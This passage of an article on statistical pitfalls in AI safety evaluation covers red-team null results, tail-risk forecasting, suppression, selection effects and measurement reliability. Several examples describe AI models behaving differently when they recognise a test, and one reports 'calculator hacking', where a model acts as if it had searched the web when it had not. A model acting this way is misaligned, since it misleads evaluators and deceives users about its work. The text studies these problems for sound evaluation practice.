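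The formula also implies that one clean campaign can favour "acceptable" by at most 1/(1 − q₁), even if the team never breaks an acceptable system (q₀ = 0). This limit is 10 to 1 for a team that finds 90% of unsafe systems and 2 to 1 for a team that finds half. Medical reviewers face a similar problem when a trial reports no serious adverse effects. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises them to ask how thorough the detection methods were, how many patients the investigators followed, and for how long. To estimate q₁, a red team needs a positive control, a system known to have the fault.

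In these calculations, the whole campaign is one trial, because an expert who sends a hundred probes chooses each one based on the last answer. If she settles on an unpromising approach after the third probe, the remaining 97 may all explore it. An independent second trial would start from the beginning, with another tester or a new random seed and no shared notes.

Counting the probes in a campaign separately can greatly exaggerate the strength of a null result. If 100 probes are treated as 100 independent trials, the zero-event bound is about 3%. If they are treated as one campaign, the bound is 95%, so campaigns of this kind could still succeed most of the time. The bound falls to 45% after five clean campaigns and to 26% after ten.

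### From test prompts to use

Zero failures in 520 prompts exclude a failure rate above 0.57% only for prompts drawn in the same way. Suppose a model fails only when a user pastes in a long legal contract. It will almost certainly pass a test that contains almost no contracts, but it will fail nearly every time at a law firm that uses it only for such contracts. Without an assumption about how the test prompts relate to the prompts in actual use, a test with no failures puts no limit on the failure rate in use.

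If no type of prompt is more than c times as common in use as in the test, the failure rate in use is at most c times the rate on the test distribution. With c = 10, the bound of 0.57% becomes 5.7%. But if users send a type of prompt that the test can never include, no finite c exists, and the evaluator has to argue separately that this type is safe or rare.

Test prompts can be quite unlike ordinary requests. Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real user queries and found that the benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the queries. However, most chatbot users aren't attackers, and the benchmarks may resemble the requests of those who are. Kaur knows of no large public collection of attackers' requests that could be used to check this.

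OpenAI has compared test results with violation rates in actual use for several models. Its "Challenging Prompts" tests use real requests that made earlier models misbehave. Williams and colleagues report that the extremism test found 0.0% unsafe responses for four successive GPT-5-series models, while graders flagged 0.1, 2.0, 0.8 and 4.6 extremism violations per 100,000 responses in actual use. The first figure can represent only about one case, so the twentyfold rise from it is very uncertain. For non-violent wrongdoing, the test result fell from 7.7% to 0.0% between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, while the rate in actual use fell only from 13.2 to 11.4 per 100,000.

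Their alternative is to take real conversations with the previous model and have the new model write the next reply, which brings the test distribution much closer to actual use. When a category's rate in use changed by at least a factor of 1.5, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 comparable cases, against 7 of 13 for Challenging Prompts. The simulation did not beat simply assuming that GPT-5.4's rates would equal the previous model's.

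The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses for GPT-5.4, and the actual rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their large errors to differences between the simulated and real environments, not to the choice of conversations, so realistic prompts alone don't guarantee an accurate bound.

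They also looked for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody had listed in advance, and found none after GPT-5.4's release. For a named failure that graders always recognise, the rule of three would give an upper bound of 3/700,000, or 0.0004%. Their threshold is almost seven times as high, at 0.00286%, because they assumed that the audit would detect a new behaviour only if it appeared at least 10 times, and they allowed for up to 10 new behaviours. Those assumptions require about 20 expected occurrences instead of 3. The evidence that the audit would detect even 10 occurrences is only one retrospective success with a fairly common behaviour. A catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations would have about a 90% chance of not appearing in a sample of a million.

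### Many answers to one prompt

A test with no observed failures can also miss failures on the prompts it includes, because most models answer the same prompt differently each time. If a prompt is sampled once and the answer is safe, the upper 95% confidence bound on the failure rate for that prompt is still 95%.

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests to five small open models. For each request, they first collected one answer by having the model choose the most probable next word at every step, and then collected 10,000 randomly sampled answers. The table gives the share of requests with at least one harmful answer.

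| Model | One answer | 10,000 answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

An automated judge decided which answers were harmful, and even rare mistakes matter when each request gets 10,000 answers. If the judge wrongly flagged one safe answer in 10,000, about 63% of requests that got only safe answers would appear in the last column. But the same judge flagged an answer to only 17.9% of requests for Olmo, so false alarms probably don't explain most of the increase for the Llama and Qwen models.

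Rewording a request can change the chance of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. Phi-4's estimated chance was below one in a million for one request about spreading xenophobia, but 19% for the most harmful of 25 ordinary rewordings. Observing no harmful answers to one wording is therefore weak evidence that other wordings of the same request are safe.

### Forecasting failures that have not yet occurred

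Prompts that almost never cause a failure can still help predict one. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate each prompt's *elicitation probability*, the chance that a random answer to it shows the behaviour. They then extrapolate from the riskiest test prompts to the riskiest prompt in a much larger deployment:

1. Convert each elicitation probability p to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises with p.
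2. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line, ln S(ψ) = aψ + b, where S(ψ) is the share of prompts that score above ψ.
3. For a deployment of n prompts, find the score that a share of 1/n would exceed, ψ = −(ln n + b)/a, and convert it back to a probability.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the study of the largest values in large samples. For many distributions, the distribution of the largest value approaches the Gumbel distribution as the sample grows, and the Gumbel's upper tail is approximately straight on this scale.

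Suppose the riskiest prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁶, and the riskiest in 1,000 has 10⁻⁴. This tenfold increase in the number of prompts shrinks the exponent by a third, from −6 to −4. If that pattern continues, the forecast probability is about 0.2% for the riskiest of 10,000 prompts and 1.7% for the riskiest of 100,000. A developer who asked each of the 1,000 test prompts once would almost certainly have seen no failures.

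Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. When they used 900 requests to forecast the riskiest of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of 10 of the measured value, compared with 72% across all sample sizes. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, while those from a simpler method that fits a normal distribution to all the scores were too low 72% of the time.

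The average error was still 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72% figure, the forecasts that missed by more than a factor of 10 must have been off by more than three orders of magnitude on average. A developer can't tell in advance whether a forecast will be one of these, so the method seems more useful for deciding where to test further than for certifying that a failure won't happen.

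The difficulty comes partly from fitting the line to only ten prompts. In the example above, if the riskiest of the 1,000 prompts had a measured failure rate of 1 in 30,000 instead of 1 in 10,000, the forecast for 100,000 prompts would fall from 1.7% to about 0.3%. The method also cannot be used if every prompt gives zero failures in repeated sampling, because there are then no scores to fit. When fewer than ten prompts had a non-zero result, Jones and colleagues increased the answers per prompt from 100 to 500.

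Most of the tests avoided this problem by calculating the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which requires no sampling. But a model can give the same information in many other words, so this probability may be a poor guide to the actual risk. A smaller test sampled complete answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked for a key term. Three times out of four, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the riskiest prompt would exceed a 50% chance of failure.

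An extrapolation can also fail because the dangerous prompts differ in kind from the tested ones. If a model misbehaves only after a particular trigger phrase, prompts without the phrase may show no gradual rise in risk, and a line fitted to them will miss the danger. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that a test set may be too small to reach the extreme tail. They also assume that test and deployment prompts come from the same distribution, although attackers adapt and users find new applications. Their largest extrapolations covered about three orders of magnitude, so going from a thousand test prompts to billions of real ones would go well beyond what they checked.

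Later evidence on unseen prompts is encouraging but limited. Angell and colleagues used 30% of a set of 7,725 reworded requests to predict the worst risks in the other 70%, and the predictions were close. But they split the set at random, so nearly every request in the second group had a paraphrase in the first. The second group was also only a little over twice as large as the first.

Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, estimate small probabilities without extrapolating a line. Their method starts with random prompts and works in stages, keeping the prompts that produce the most severe behaviour and searching among similar ones for worse cases. If each of three stages keeps the top 10%, and 20% of the final prompts cross the threshold, the estimated probability is 0.1³ × 0.2, or 1 in 5,000. They used as few as 200 evaluations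 to estimate how often models produce extremely long answers. The method requires a behaviour with degrees of severity, because if every prompt scores zero, there is no basis for choosing which to keep. The prompts are also artificial strings generated from another model's vocabulary, and Eshra and colleagues caution that the probabilities are for comparing models under controlled conditions, not for estimating how often a behaviour will occur in use.

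## Influences that cancel each other out

More data can't reveal an effect that a second influence offsets. An evaluator who suspects such an offset has to work out what the second influence could be, then measure it or remove it.

### How two effects add up to zero

Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether more capable models misbehave more. Let X be a model's capability, M how often it recognises that it is in a test, and Y how often it misbehaves there, all scaled to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Two regression equations relate them:

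M = aX + e₁

Y = c′X + bM + e₂

Here a is the effect of capability on recognition, and b is the effect of recognition on misbehaviour. The *direct effect*, c′, is the part of capability's effect that does not pass through recognition. The terms e₁ and e₂ stand for everything else that affects M and Y, and we assume that they are unrelated to X and to each other. Substituting the first equation into the second gives

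Y = (c′ + ab)X + be₁ + e₂.

An evaluator who compares only capability and misbehaviour therefore estimates c′ + ab, where c′ is the direct effect and ab, the product of the two links through recognition, is the *indirect effect*.

```
              recognises the test
            /                     \
        +0.8                       -0.5
          /                         \
   capability -------- +0.4 -------> misbehaviour
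```

With these invented numbers, the total is 0.4 + 0.8 × (−0.5) = 0. The true correlation between capability and misbehaviour is zero, so the estimate will be close to zero whether the evaluator tests 100 models or 10,000. Yet among models that recognise tests equally often, a model that is one standard deviation more capable misbehaves 0.4 standard deviations more. Statisticians call this offsetting *suppression*.

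Whether the zero is misleading depends on the claim. It is correct for misbehaviour in this test. But if real work looks less like a test, recognition offsets less of the direct effect, and the more capable models will misbehave more in use. (How often real models recognise tests, and what they do then, is a separate empirical question.)

### Measuring how much cancels

Sium, Shafee and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Inconsistent Mediation*, propose a measure of how much of the separate effects disappears from the total:

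degree of suppression = 1 − |total effect| / (sum of the absolute path effects).

It is 0 when every path pushes in the same direction and 1 when the paths offset each other completely. In the capability example it is 1 − 0/(0.4 + 0.4) = 1.

A real example is a randomised trial of ATLAS, a programme to discourage high school football players from using anabolic steroids. The programme lowered players' intentions to use steroids by 0.139 overall, but it also gave them more reasons to use steroids, which raised intentions by 0.042. The direct effect was −0.181, so the degree of suppression was 1 − 0.139/(0.181 + 0.042), or 0.38. The programme still worked, but less well than it would have without the increase in reasons.

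The 0.38 comes from published point estimates and has no confidence interval. Sium and colleagues warn that standard approximate intervals may perform poorly when the total effect or a path effect is near zero. This is a serious limitation for studying null results. In their simulations with a true value of 0.97, estimates from samples of 500 ranged from 0.65 to 1.00.

The degree of suppression also depends on which paths the analyst counts. In another example from Sium and colleagues, a treatment raises a risk by 0.60 through blood pressure, lowers it by 0.55 through inflammation, and raises it by 0.10 directly. The degree of suppression is 0.88, but it would be zero if the analyst combined the two indirect paths into one with an effect of 0.05. The measure also ignores the absolute size of the effects, so paths of +0.001 and −0.001 score 1, the maximum. Sium and colleagues therefore recommend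 reporting the path effects alongside the measure and justifying the choice of paths.

For outcomes such as "misbehaved or didn't", the measure is applied to log-odds. With odds ratios, the coefficient for capability can change when the analyst adds a variable to the model, even if that variable is neither a mediator nor a confounder. A changed coefficient is therefore poor evidence of suppression, and calculating the indirect effect as a times b is safer.

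### What "suppressor" has meant

According to *Suppression situations in psychological research* (1991), Paul Horst noticed in 1941 that a variable uncorrelated with an outcome can still improve predictions of that outcome because it correlates with another predictor. He called such variables suppressors because they remove irrelevant variation from the other predictor.

Suppose that a benchmark score correlates 0.5 with how well models do real work, and that familiarity with the benchmark's answer format correlates 0.5 with the score but not at all with real work. Adding familiarity to the regression raises the score's coefficient from 0.5 to 0.67, because the analyst is comparing models that are equally familiar with the format.

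In 1974 the psychologist Anthony Conger broadened the definition to any variable that increases the predictive weight of another when it is included. Test recognition fits his definition because including it raises the coefficient for capability from 0 to 0.4, but it doesn't fit Horst's because it correlates with misbehaviour at −0.18.

MacKinnon, Krull and Lockwood (2000), in *Equivalence of the mediation, confounding and suppression effect*, connected suppression to mediation and confounding. A *mediator* carries part of an effect from one variable to another, as recognition does above, and a *confounder* causes both variables. In all three cases, the analyst measures how much the association between X and Y changes after adding a third variable. Mediation and confounding are statistically identical, so the analyst needs knowledge of the subject to tell them apart. No regression on the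 capability data could establish whether capability leads to recognition or whether something else, such as longer training, causes both.

### A confounder that pushes the other way

*Suppressor Effects* (Williams, 2015) uses the example of Head Start, an American programme that prepares disadvantaged children for school. Poverty makes children more likely to take part and also lowers their achievement. A raw comparison of participants with other children will therefore understate the programme's benefit, and could hide it completely.

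Safety training could also appear to have no effect when it does have one. Suppose it lowers misbehaviour by 0.3, but developers give more of it to more capable models (an association of 0.6), and capability raises misbehaviour by 0.5. The observed association between training and misbehaviour is then −0.3 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0. A reader might conclude that safety training does nothing, even though more of it would make any given model behave better.

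Unlike the mediator in the first example, this confounder makes zero an incorrect estimate of the *total* effect. The evaluator needs to compare models of similar capability or, better, give several copies of one model randomly chosen amounts of safety training.

### Subgroups with opposite effects

An average can also be close to zero because an intervention helps in some situations and harms in others. In *Intra-Fairness Dynamics*, Paraschou, Clemmensen and Das (2026) trained three open models to show less gender bias, then tested them for other kinds of bias with BBQ, a multiple-choice benchmark of social stereotypes. Half of its questions are ambiguous, so the correct answer is "unknown" or an equivalent. The other half contain enough information to identify the right person.

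Across all questions, every model became more accurate on every kind of bias. For Llama 3.1 8B, splitting the questions by context gives a different picture for three of them:

| Kind of bias | Change, all questions | Change, ambiguous | Change, enough information |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Physical appearance | +3.0 points | −14.3 points | +20.3 points |
| Sexual orientation | +3.6 points | −5.6 points | +12.6 points |
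| Disability status | +2.6 points | −4.0 points | +9.1 points |

The overall changes are small but statistically significant gains, so this is not strictly a null result. However, the overall change for physical appearance would have been zero if 59% of its questions had been ambiguous instead of half. If training made the model less likely to answer "unknown", that would explain both changes for physical appearance, because "unknown" is the right answer to every ambiguous question and the wrong answer to all the others.

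Some of the study's p-values for another model, Qwen 2.5 7B, are unreliable, including one of 1.611, which is impossible because a probability cannot exceed 1. The Llama result for physical appearance doesn't depend on them. Llama's accuracy fell from 57.6% to 43.3% on 788 ambiguous questions, a net loss of 113 correct answers. Even if every answer had changed between right and wrong, the standard error of that net loss would be about 28 questions, so the fall is at least four standard errors from zero.

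Paraschou and colleagues relate their finding to *Simpson's paradox*. In its strict form, an association has the same direction in every subgroup but disappears or reverses in the total, because the groups being compared contain different mixtures. That cannot explain their result, since each model faced the same questions before and after training, and the overall change is approximately the average of the two changes. An invented comparison of two versions of a model shows the strict form:

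| Type of scenario | Old version misbehaves | New version misbehaves |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chat | 6 of 300 (2%) | 14 of 350 (4%) |
| Autonomous task | 20 of 100 (20%) | 12 of 50 (24%) |
| All | 26 of 400 (6.5%) | 26 of 400 (6.5%) |

The new version misbehaves more often in both types of scenario, but more of its scenarios are of the safer type. This can easily happen when an evaluator compares logs from two periods of real use. If the new version had the old version's mix of scenarios, it would misbehave in 9% of them.

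A fixed set of test questions gives both versions the same mixture, so the evaluator mainly has to look for opposite effects in different subgroups. Detecting differences in effect between subgroups, called interactions, takes much larger samples than detecting average effects, so it is best to choose a few subgroups in advance. Effects can also cancel out between individual questions, as in the compressed models that had the same accuracy as their originals but got different questions right.

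### Relations that change direction

A correlation measures how well a straight line describes a relationship. Suppose models at five evenly spaced levels of capability misbehave in 14%, 8%, 6%, 8% and 14% of scenarios. The weakest models might misbehave because they misunderstand their instructions, and the strongest because they find ways around them. The best-fitting line is flat, so the correlation is zero, and so is the rank correlation, although the rate at either end is more than twice the rate in the middle.

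*The Holistic Storage of Verb+Up Phrases in Text-based and Audio-based Language Models* (Houghton, Zhou and Pluth, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which people listened for *up* in phrases such as "pick up". They responded faster to moderately common phrases than to rare ones, but more slowly again to very common phrases, possibly because people store the most familiar phrases as single units.

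Houghton and colleagues looked for similar storage in AI models. They trained classifiers to recognise *up* from a model's internal representation of the word, then applied them to verb phrases. A lower score means *up* looks less like the separate word, which they interpret as a sign that the model stores the phrase as a unit. They related this score to each phrase's frequency and predictability (how likely *up* is after that verb).

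In one test, the effect of predictability was −0.09 in a model with 125 million parameters, −0.87 in one with 350 million, and +0.14 in one with 1.3 billion. An evaluator who compared only the smallest and largest models would have found little difference and missed the much larger effect in the middle one. The test included only one model of each size, so it isn't clear whether the pattern comes from size or from chance differences in training.

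Plotting the data before fitting a line is the simplest protection. If the plot suggests a curve, the evaluator can add a squared term or compare averages in several ranges, preferably on new data.

### Selection before the evaluation

An association can also disappear before the evaluator collects any data. Suppose a developer has 100 capable checkpoints (saved versions of a model), of which 40 misbehave, and 100 weaker ones, of which 20 misbehave. The developer screens only the capable checkpoints, holds back 25 of the 40 that misbehave, and releases the rest along with all the weaker ones. An evaluator who tests every released checkpoint would then find the same 20% rate of misbehavior in both groups (15 of 75 capable checkpoints and 20 of 100 weaker ones).

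An outside evaluator tests every checkpoint the developer has released. Misbehaviour appears in 15 of the 75 capable checkpoints and 20 of the 100 weaker ones, a rate of 20% in both groups. The evaluator correctly finds no difference among released checkpoints, but would be wrong to conclude that greater capability doesn't make misbehaviour more common during development.

Here the evaluator can't adjust for release using the data alone, because every checkpoint in it has been released. If the developer discloses how many checkpoints it held back, the evaluator can correct the rates by counting each of the 15 remaining failures as 40/15, or about 2.7, failures. If the screening had caught all 40, there would be no failures left to weight, and the evaluator would need access to the unreleased checkpoints.

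### Whether cancellation is too unlikely to matter

In the first example, a direct effect of exactly 0.4 offset an indirect effect of exactly −0.4, which looks like a remarkable coincidence. Many methods for inferring causes from data rule out such coincidences by assuming *faithfulness*. *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery* (2026) explains that under this assumption, variables are statistically independent only when the structure of the causal diagram requires it. The capability example violates the assumption because capability and misbehaviour are uncorrelated even though two paths connect them.

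The usual defence is geometric. Exact cancellation requires c′ = −ab, as *Causal Discovery Grounding and the Naturalness Assumption* (2026) explains. In the three-dimensional space of possible values for a, b and c′, the points that satisfy this equation form a surface, which has no volume. If the three values come from any smooth distribution, the probability that they satisfy the equation exactly is zero.

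An evaluator sees only an estimate of the underlying relationship, which can be too close to zero to distinguish from an exact zero. For this reason, *Relaxing Faithfulness with Intervention-Only Causal Discovery* (2026) describes a stricter assumption, which requires every causally connected pair of variables to have a correlation above some threshold. Violations of this stricter assumption take up volume in the space of possible parameters, because they include all the points near the surface where influences cancel exactly.

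If a, b and c′ are each equally likely to be anything from −1 to 1, the total effect lies within 0.1 of zero about 10% of the time. Many of those cases involve only weak effects. In about 3% of all cases, however, the direct effect is larger than 0.3 in magnitude but is nearly cancelled, leaving a total within 0.1 of zero. Detecting a correlation of 0.1 with 80% power takes about 780 independent models, far more than any evaluator is likely to have.

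Some systems also cancel influences by design. Kennaway (2015) points out in *When causation does not imply correlation* that control systems show correlations indistinguishable from zero between variables with strong causal connections, even when the systems' parameters change. A thermostat increases the heating when the weather gets colder, so room temperature may barely correlate with the weather or the heating, although both affect it strongly.

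AI developers can also mask a link between capability and misbehaviour. A developer may keep adding safety training until misbehaviour in a standard test falls to an acceptable level. If more capable models misbehave more to begin with, they will receive more training, and all models will end up with similar scores. The resulting flat relationship between capability and misbehaviour would be weak evidence that capability creates no additional risk.

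### Looking for a masked effect

The first step is to draw the causal diagram before seeing the results and mark the expected sign on each arrow. Any path whose sign is opposite to that of the direct effect could cancel it out. In a study of how capability affects misbehaviour, the evaluator might include test recognition and the amount of safety training as mediators, and length of training as a confounder. The diagram should also show how models or scenarios entered the dataset, since selection can offset an effect too.

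The role of each variable determines what to do with it:

| Role of the third variable | What adjusting for it does |
| --- | --- |
| Confounder (causes both X and Y) | Removes a bias |
| Mediator (X affects it, and it affects Y) | Changes the question from the total effect to the direct effect |
| Common effect (X and Y both affect it) | Creates a bias |

The evaluator can adjust for the variable by including it in a regression or by *stratifying*, which means comparing only models or scenarios that are alike on it. Stratifying is easier to inspect, and a plot of each stratum will also show curved relationships and opposite effects. With few models, though, each stratum may contain only two or three.

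Adjusting for a third variable makes the estimated direct effect less precise when that variable is closely related to X. If their correlation is r, the variance of the estimate is larger by a factor of 1/(1 − r²), the *variance inflation factor*. In the capability example r is 0.8, so the factor is 1/0.36, or about 2.8, and the standard error is about 1.7 times as large. Detecting the direct effect of 0.4 with 80% power would take about 124 independent models, compared with about 45 if the two variables were uncorrelated and the unexplained variance were the same.

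An adjusted estimate can therefore be null because there is too little data, even when the suppression is real. With 30 models, the evaluator in this example would have less than a one in three chance of finding the direct effect after adjusting for recognition.

An experiment can reduce the number of models needed. If the evaluator could rewrite the scenarios so that no model recognised them as tests, capability could no longer affect misbehaviour through recognition. A simple comparison of capability with misbehaviour would then estimate the direct effect, and about 45 models would be enough. Alternatively, the evaluator could run each scenario with and without an obvious sign that it is a test. Either approach works only if the change affects only recognition, so the two versions need to be equally difficult and offer the same opportunities to misbehave.

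### Adjusting for the wrong variable

Adjusting for every variable the evaluator has measured can introduce bias, because adjusting for a common effect of two variables, or *collider*, creates an association between them where none exists. *A Unification of Mediator, Confounder, and Collider Effects* (2021) adds colliders to the comparison of mediators and confounders because researchers in prevention science seldom consider colliders.

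Suppose 20 of 100 capable checkpoints misbehave, and so do 20 of 100 weaker ones, so capability makes no difference. The developer sends expert reviewers every capable checkpoint and every weaker one that misbehaves. Among the reviewed checkpoints, 20% of the capable ones and 100% of the weaker ones misbehave. An evaluator who adjusts for review status, or studies only reviewed checkpoints, will conclude that capability greatly reduces misbehaviour.

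A less obvious version arises when a supposed mediator shares a cause with the outcome. *CRP and SAA1 Haplotypes Are Associated with Both C-Reactive Protein and Serum Amyloid A Levels* reports what looks like almost complete suppression. Variants of the gene SAA1 were associated with levels of the blood protein SAA, which were associated with levels of another protein, CRP. None of the variants had a significant total effect on CRP. After adjustment for SAA, direct effects appeared that were similar in size to the indirect effects but opposite in sign.

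However, both proteins rise with inflammation. The results would look the same if inflammation explained the association between SAA and CRP, and the gene variants had no effect on CRP. Among people with equal SAA levels, those whose variant raises SAA will tend to have less inflammation, and therefore less CRP, so the analyst would find a negative direct effect that doesn't exist. The study also found this pattern between a CRP variant and SAA levels, which a shared cause would predict too.

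Adjusting for test recognition could run into the same problem. A tendency to think carefully about instructions might make models both more likely to recognise a test and less likely to misbehave. The evaluator would then have to measure that tendency or experimentally vary whether models recognise the test.

Adjustment can even make a real effect appear to be zero. *Statistical and Causal Robustness for Causal Null Hypothesis Tests* (2023) constructs a case in which a treatment has a true effect of 2. The analyst adjusts for the observed variable, but an unobserved one contributes −2, so the adjusted association is exactly zero.

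### Rescuing a null result

Someone who dislikes a null result can always suggest that an unknown suppressor is hiding the effect, and a determined analyst can usually find a candidate. In an ordinary linear regression, the estimated total effect equals the direct effect c′ plus the indirect effect ab, so if the total is zero, c′ must equal −ab. Any variable related to capability, and to misbehaviour after adjustment for capability, will therefore appear to cancel a direct effect of equal size. The degree of suppression will be 1 simply because the total is zero, so it is not evidence that the two paths are causal.

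An indirect effect can also appear by chance. Many properties of a model are strongly related to its capability, so the first link is easy to establish. If an analyst tests 20 such properties without correcting for multiple tests, at least one will probably show a significant second link, and therefore an apparent indirect effect, even if none is related to misbehaviour.

*Number of children and maternal mental health in the context of China's fertility policy transition* found no significant association between the number of children and the mental health of employed mothers. The researchers correctly argued that a null total effect doesn't rule out opposing paths, and then examined family environment to explain the result. They found an indirect effect through family conflict of 0.045 for anxiety, with an interval from 0.020 to 0.072. Because the null result prompted this search, the finding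 is better treated as a hypothesis to test in a new sample than as an explanation of the result in the original one.

Ludlow and Klein (2014), in *Suppressor Variables*, distinguish variables that researchers test as suppressors from variables that they find acting as suppressors. An evaluator can take a tested suppressor seriously if the plan named the variable and predicted whether its links to the other variables would be positive or negative before anyone saw the results, and if the adjusted effect is distinguishable from zero. Ideally, the effect should also appear in new models or in an experiment that changes the suspected mediator. If nobody has done this, the possibility of an unnamed suppressor is no reason to reject a well-powered null result.

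The study of verb phrases shows one way to check a suspected case of cancellation, and how hard it can be to settle. Houghton and colleagues also tested Whisper, a speech recognition model with an encoder that processes audio and a decoder that produces text. In the decoder, more frequent phrases had lower scores (an effect of −0.18). When they repeated the test with a classifier that had also learned to recognise *up* inside longer words, the effect of frequency was +0.05 (interval −0.11 to 0.22). Either the effect had disappeared, or frequency's correlation with predictability was hiding it.

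They first worked out when such a change of sign is possible. With two standardised predictors, the coefficient of the one that is less correlated with the outcome is

β = (r_weak − r_strong × r₁₂) / (1 − r₁₂²),

where r_weak and r_strong are the predictors' correlations with the outcome and r₁₂ is the correlation between them. For the decoder these were −0.022, −0.129 and 0.306, so β is about +0.02 although the simple correlation is negative. The variance inflation factor was only 1.10. A low factor shows that adjustment costs little precision, but it can't rule out a change of sign, because it ignores the outcome.

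This check flagged three of the ten conditions they examined. They then compared the effect of frequency by itself with its effect after adjustment for predictability:

| Part of Whisper and classifier | Frequency alone | With predictability | Interpretation by Houghton and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Encoder, broader classifier | 0.09 (0.04 to 0.15) | 0.19 (0.10 to 0.28) | Real positive effect |
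| Encoder, original classifier | Sign uncertain | 0.06 (−0.03 to 0.14) | No meaningful effect |
| Decoder, broader classifier | −0.09 (−0.18 to 0.01) | 0.05 (−0.11 to 0.22) | Suppression |

The comparison helps separate the cases. In the second row, frequency has no clear effect with or without predictability in the model, so this gives no evidence of suppression. Calling the effect negligible would still require a margin. In the first row, the effect is positive in both models and doubles after adjustment for predictability. This is suppression under Conger's definition, although Houghton and colleagues reserve the term for a change of sign.

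Their interpretation of the third row is less secure. Both intervals include zero, so the data don't establish an effect of frequency in either direction. If predictability is a confounder, the slightly negative association for frequency alone may be misleading, and the adjusted estimate near zero may be closer to the truth. Houghton and colleagues reject this explanation because the two estimates disagree, but confounding would also make them disagree. The result would be better described as "inconclusive" than as "suppression" or "no effect".

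## Measurement problems that hide a relationship

Measurement problems can hide a relationship even when no second influence offsets it. Measurement errors usually push an observed correlation or difference towards zero, and if every model scores about the same on a test, there is little variation to correlate with anything else.

### Attenuation

Think of each model's score as its true score plus random error. The *reliability* of the scores is the share of their variance across models that comes from true differences. If the errors in two tests are unrelated to each other and to the true scores, they leave the covariance between the tests unchanged but increase the variance of each. A correlation is the covariance divided by the two standard deviations, so it shrinks:

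observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of test 1 × reliability of test 2).

Random measurement error weakens observed correlations, an effect statisticians call *attenuation*. Suppose capability and deception correlate at 0.4 across models, but the deception test has a reliability of 0.6 and the capability test 0.7. An evaluator should expect to see a correlation of 0.4 × √(0.6 × 0.7), or about 0.26. With these tests, even a perfect correlation would appear as about 0.65. Detecting a correlation of 0.4 with 80% power takes about 47 models, while detecting one of 0.26 takes about 115.

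An analyst can undo the shrinkage by dividing the observed correlation by the same square root. The inputs are all estimates, so the result can exceed 1. *Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) corrects correlations between human questionnaire scales this way and clips the results at ±1.

The confidence interval needs the same correction. With 47 models and an observed correlation of zero, the 95% interval is ±0.29, which appears to rule out a correlation of 0.4. Dividing by 0.65 widens the interval to ±0.44, which includes 0.4.

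### Estimating reliability

The direct method is to run the whole evaluation twice on the same models and correlate the two sets of scores. A cheaper one is to split the items into random halves and correlate the scores on those. Each half is shorter than the full test and therefore noisier, so the analyst adjusts the result with the Spearman–Brown formula, as *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) does for two measures of language models. If a test has reliability r, one k times as long has reliability

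kr / [1 + (k − 1)r].

Halves that correlate at 0.5 imply a reliability of 0.67 for the full test. The formula also gives the reliability of a longer test. Making both tests in the example four times as long raises their reliabilities to 0.86 and 0.90 and reduces the number of models needed from 115 to about 61.

The repeated runs have to vary whatever the claim is meant to generalise over. Rerunning the same prompts captures only the randomness in a model's answers. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) uses repeated runs of AI agents to calculate an *intraclass correlation*, the share of variance that lies between questions rather than between runs of the same question. On the agent benchmark GAIA, it ranged from 0.30 to 0.77, depending on the model. This measure of reliability suits a correlation across questions, such as whether agents fail longer tasks more often, but not a correlation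 across models.

Training adds another kind of noise. *Signal and Noise* (2025) reports that scores on some benchmarks, such as BoolQ, have low statistical variability but still fluctuate between checkpoints of one training run.

### Stable averages and unstable rankings

Psychologists have found that some of their most dependable experiments are poor at measuring differences between people. Hedge, Powell and Sumner (2017) named this problem in *The reliability paradox*. A standard example is the Stroop task, in which people name the colour of the ink a word is printed in and are slower when the word names a different colour. As *Reliability and statistical power* explains, this slowing is easy to demonstrate in a small sample, but people's ranking by the size of the slowing often changes when they repeat the task.

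The same thing can happen with AI models. In the monitoring example, the notice might raise misbehaviour by 10 points on average, with the true rise varying between models by a standard deviation of 1 point. If the evaluator measures each model's rise with a standard error of 2 points, the average across 20 models is about 20 standard errors from zero. But the reliability of the individual rises is only 1/(1 + 4), or 0.2, so a correlation between the measured rise and anything else will shrink by more than half.

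Scores that measure a difference are especially prone to unreliability. If misbehaviour scores with and without the notice each have a reliability of 0.9 and correlate at 0.8 across models, the reliability of their difference is (0.9 − 0.8)/(1 − 0.8), or 0.5. Many properties that safety researchers study, including sycophancy under pressure, are measured as differences.

*Clarifying the reliability paradox* argues that low reliability weakens comparisons between groups, although many people believe it matters only for correlations. In a comparison of reasoning and non-reasoning models, for example, noise leaves the expected gap in points unchanged but increases the spread of scores within each group, so the evaluator needs more models to detect the gap.

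Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, measured how well agent benchmarks rank models. An agent consists of a model and a *scaffold*, the software that gives the model tools and turns its output into actions. On nine benchmarks, the reliability of the rankings was 0.935 to 0.994 for fixed combinations of model and scaffold, but only 0.148 to 0.841 for the underlying models. With n_t tasks and n_s scaffolds, the reliability for models is

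M / [M + T/n_t + S/n_s + E/(n_t × n_s)].

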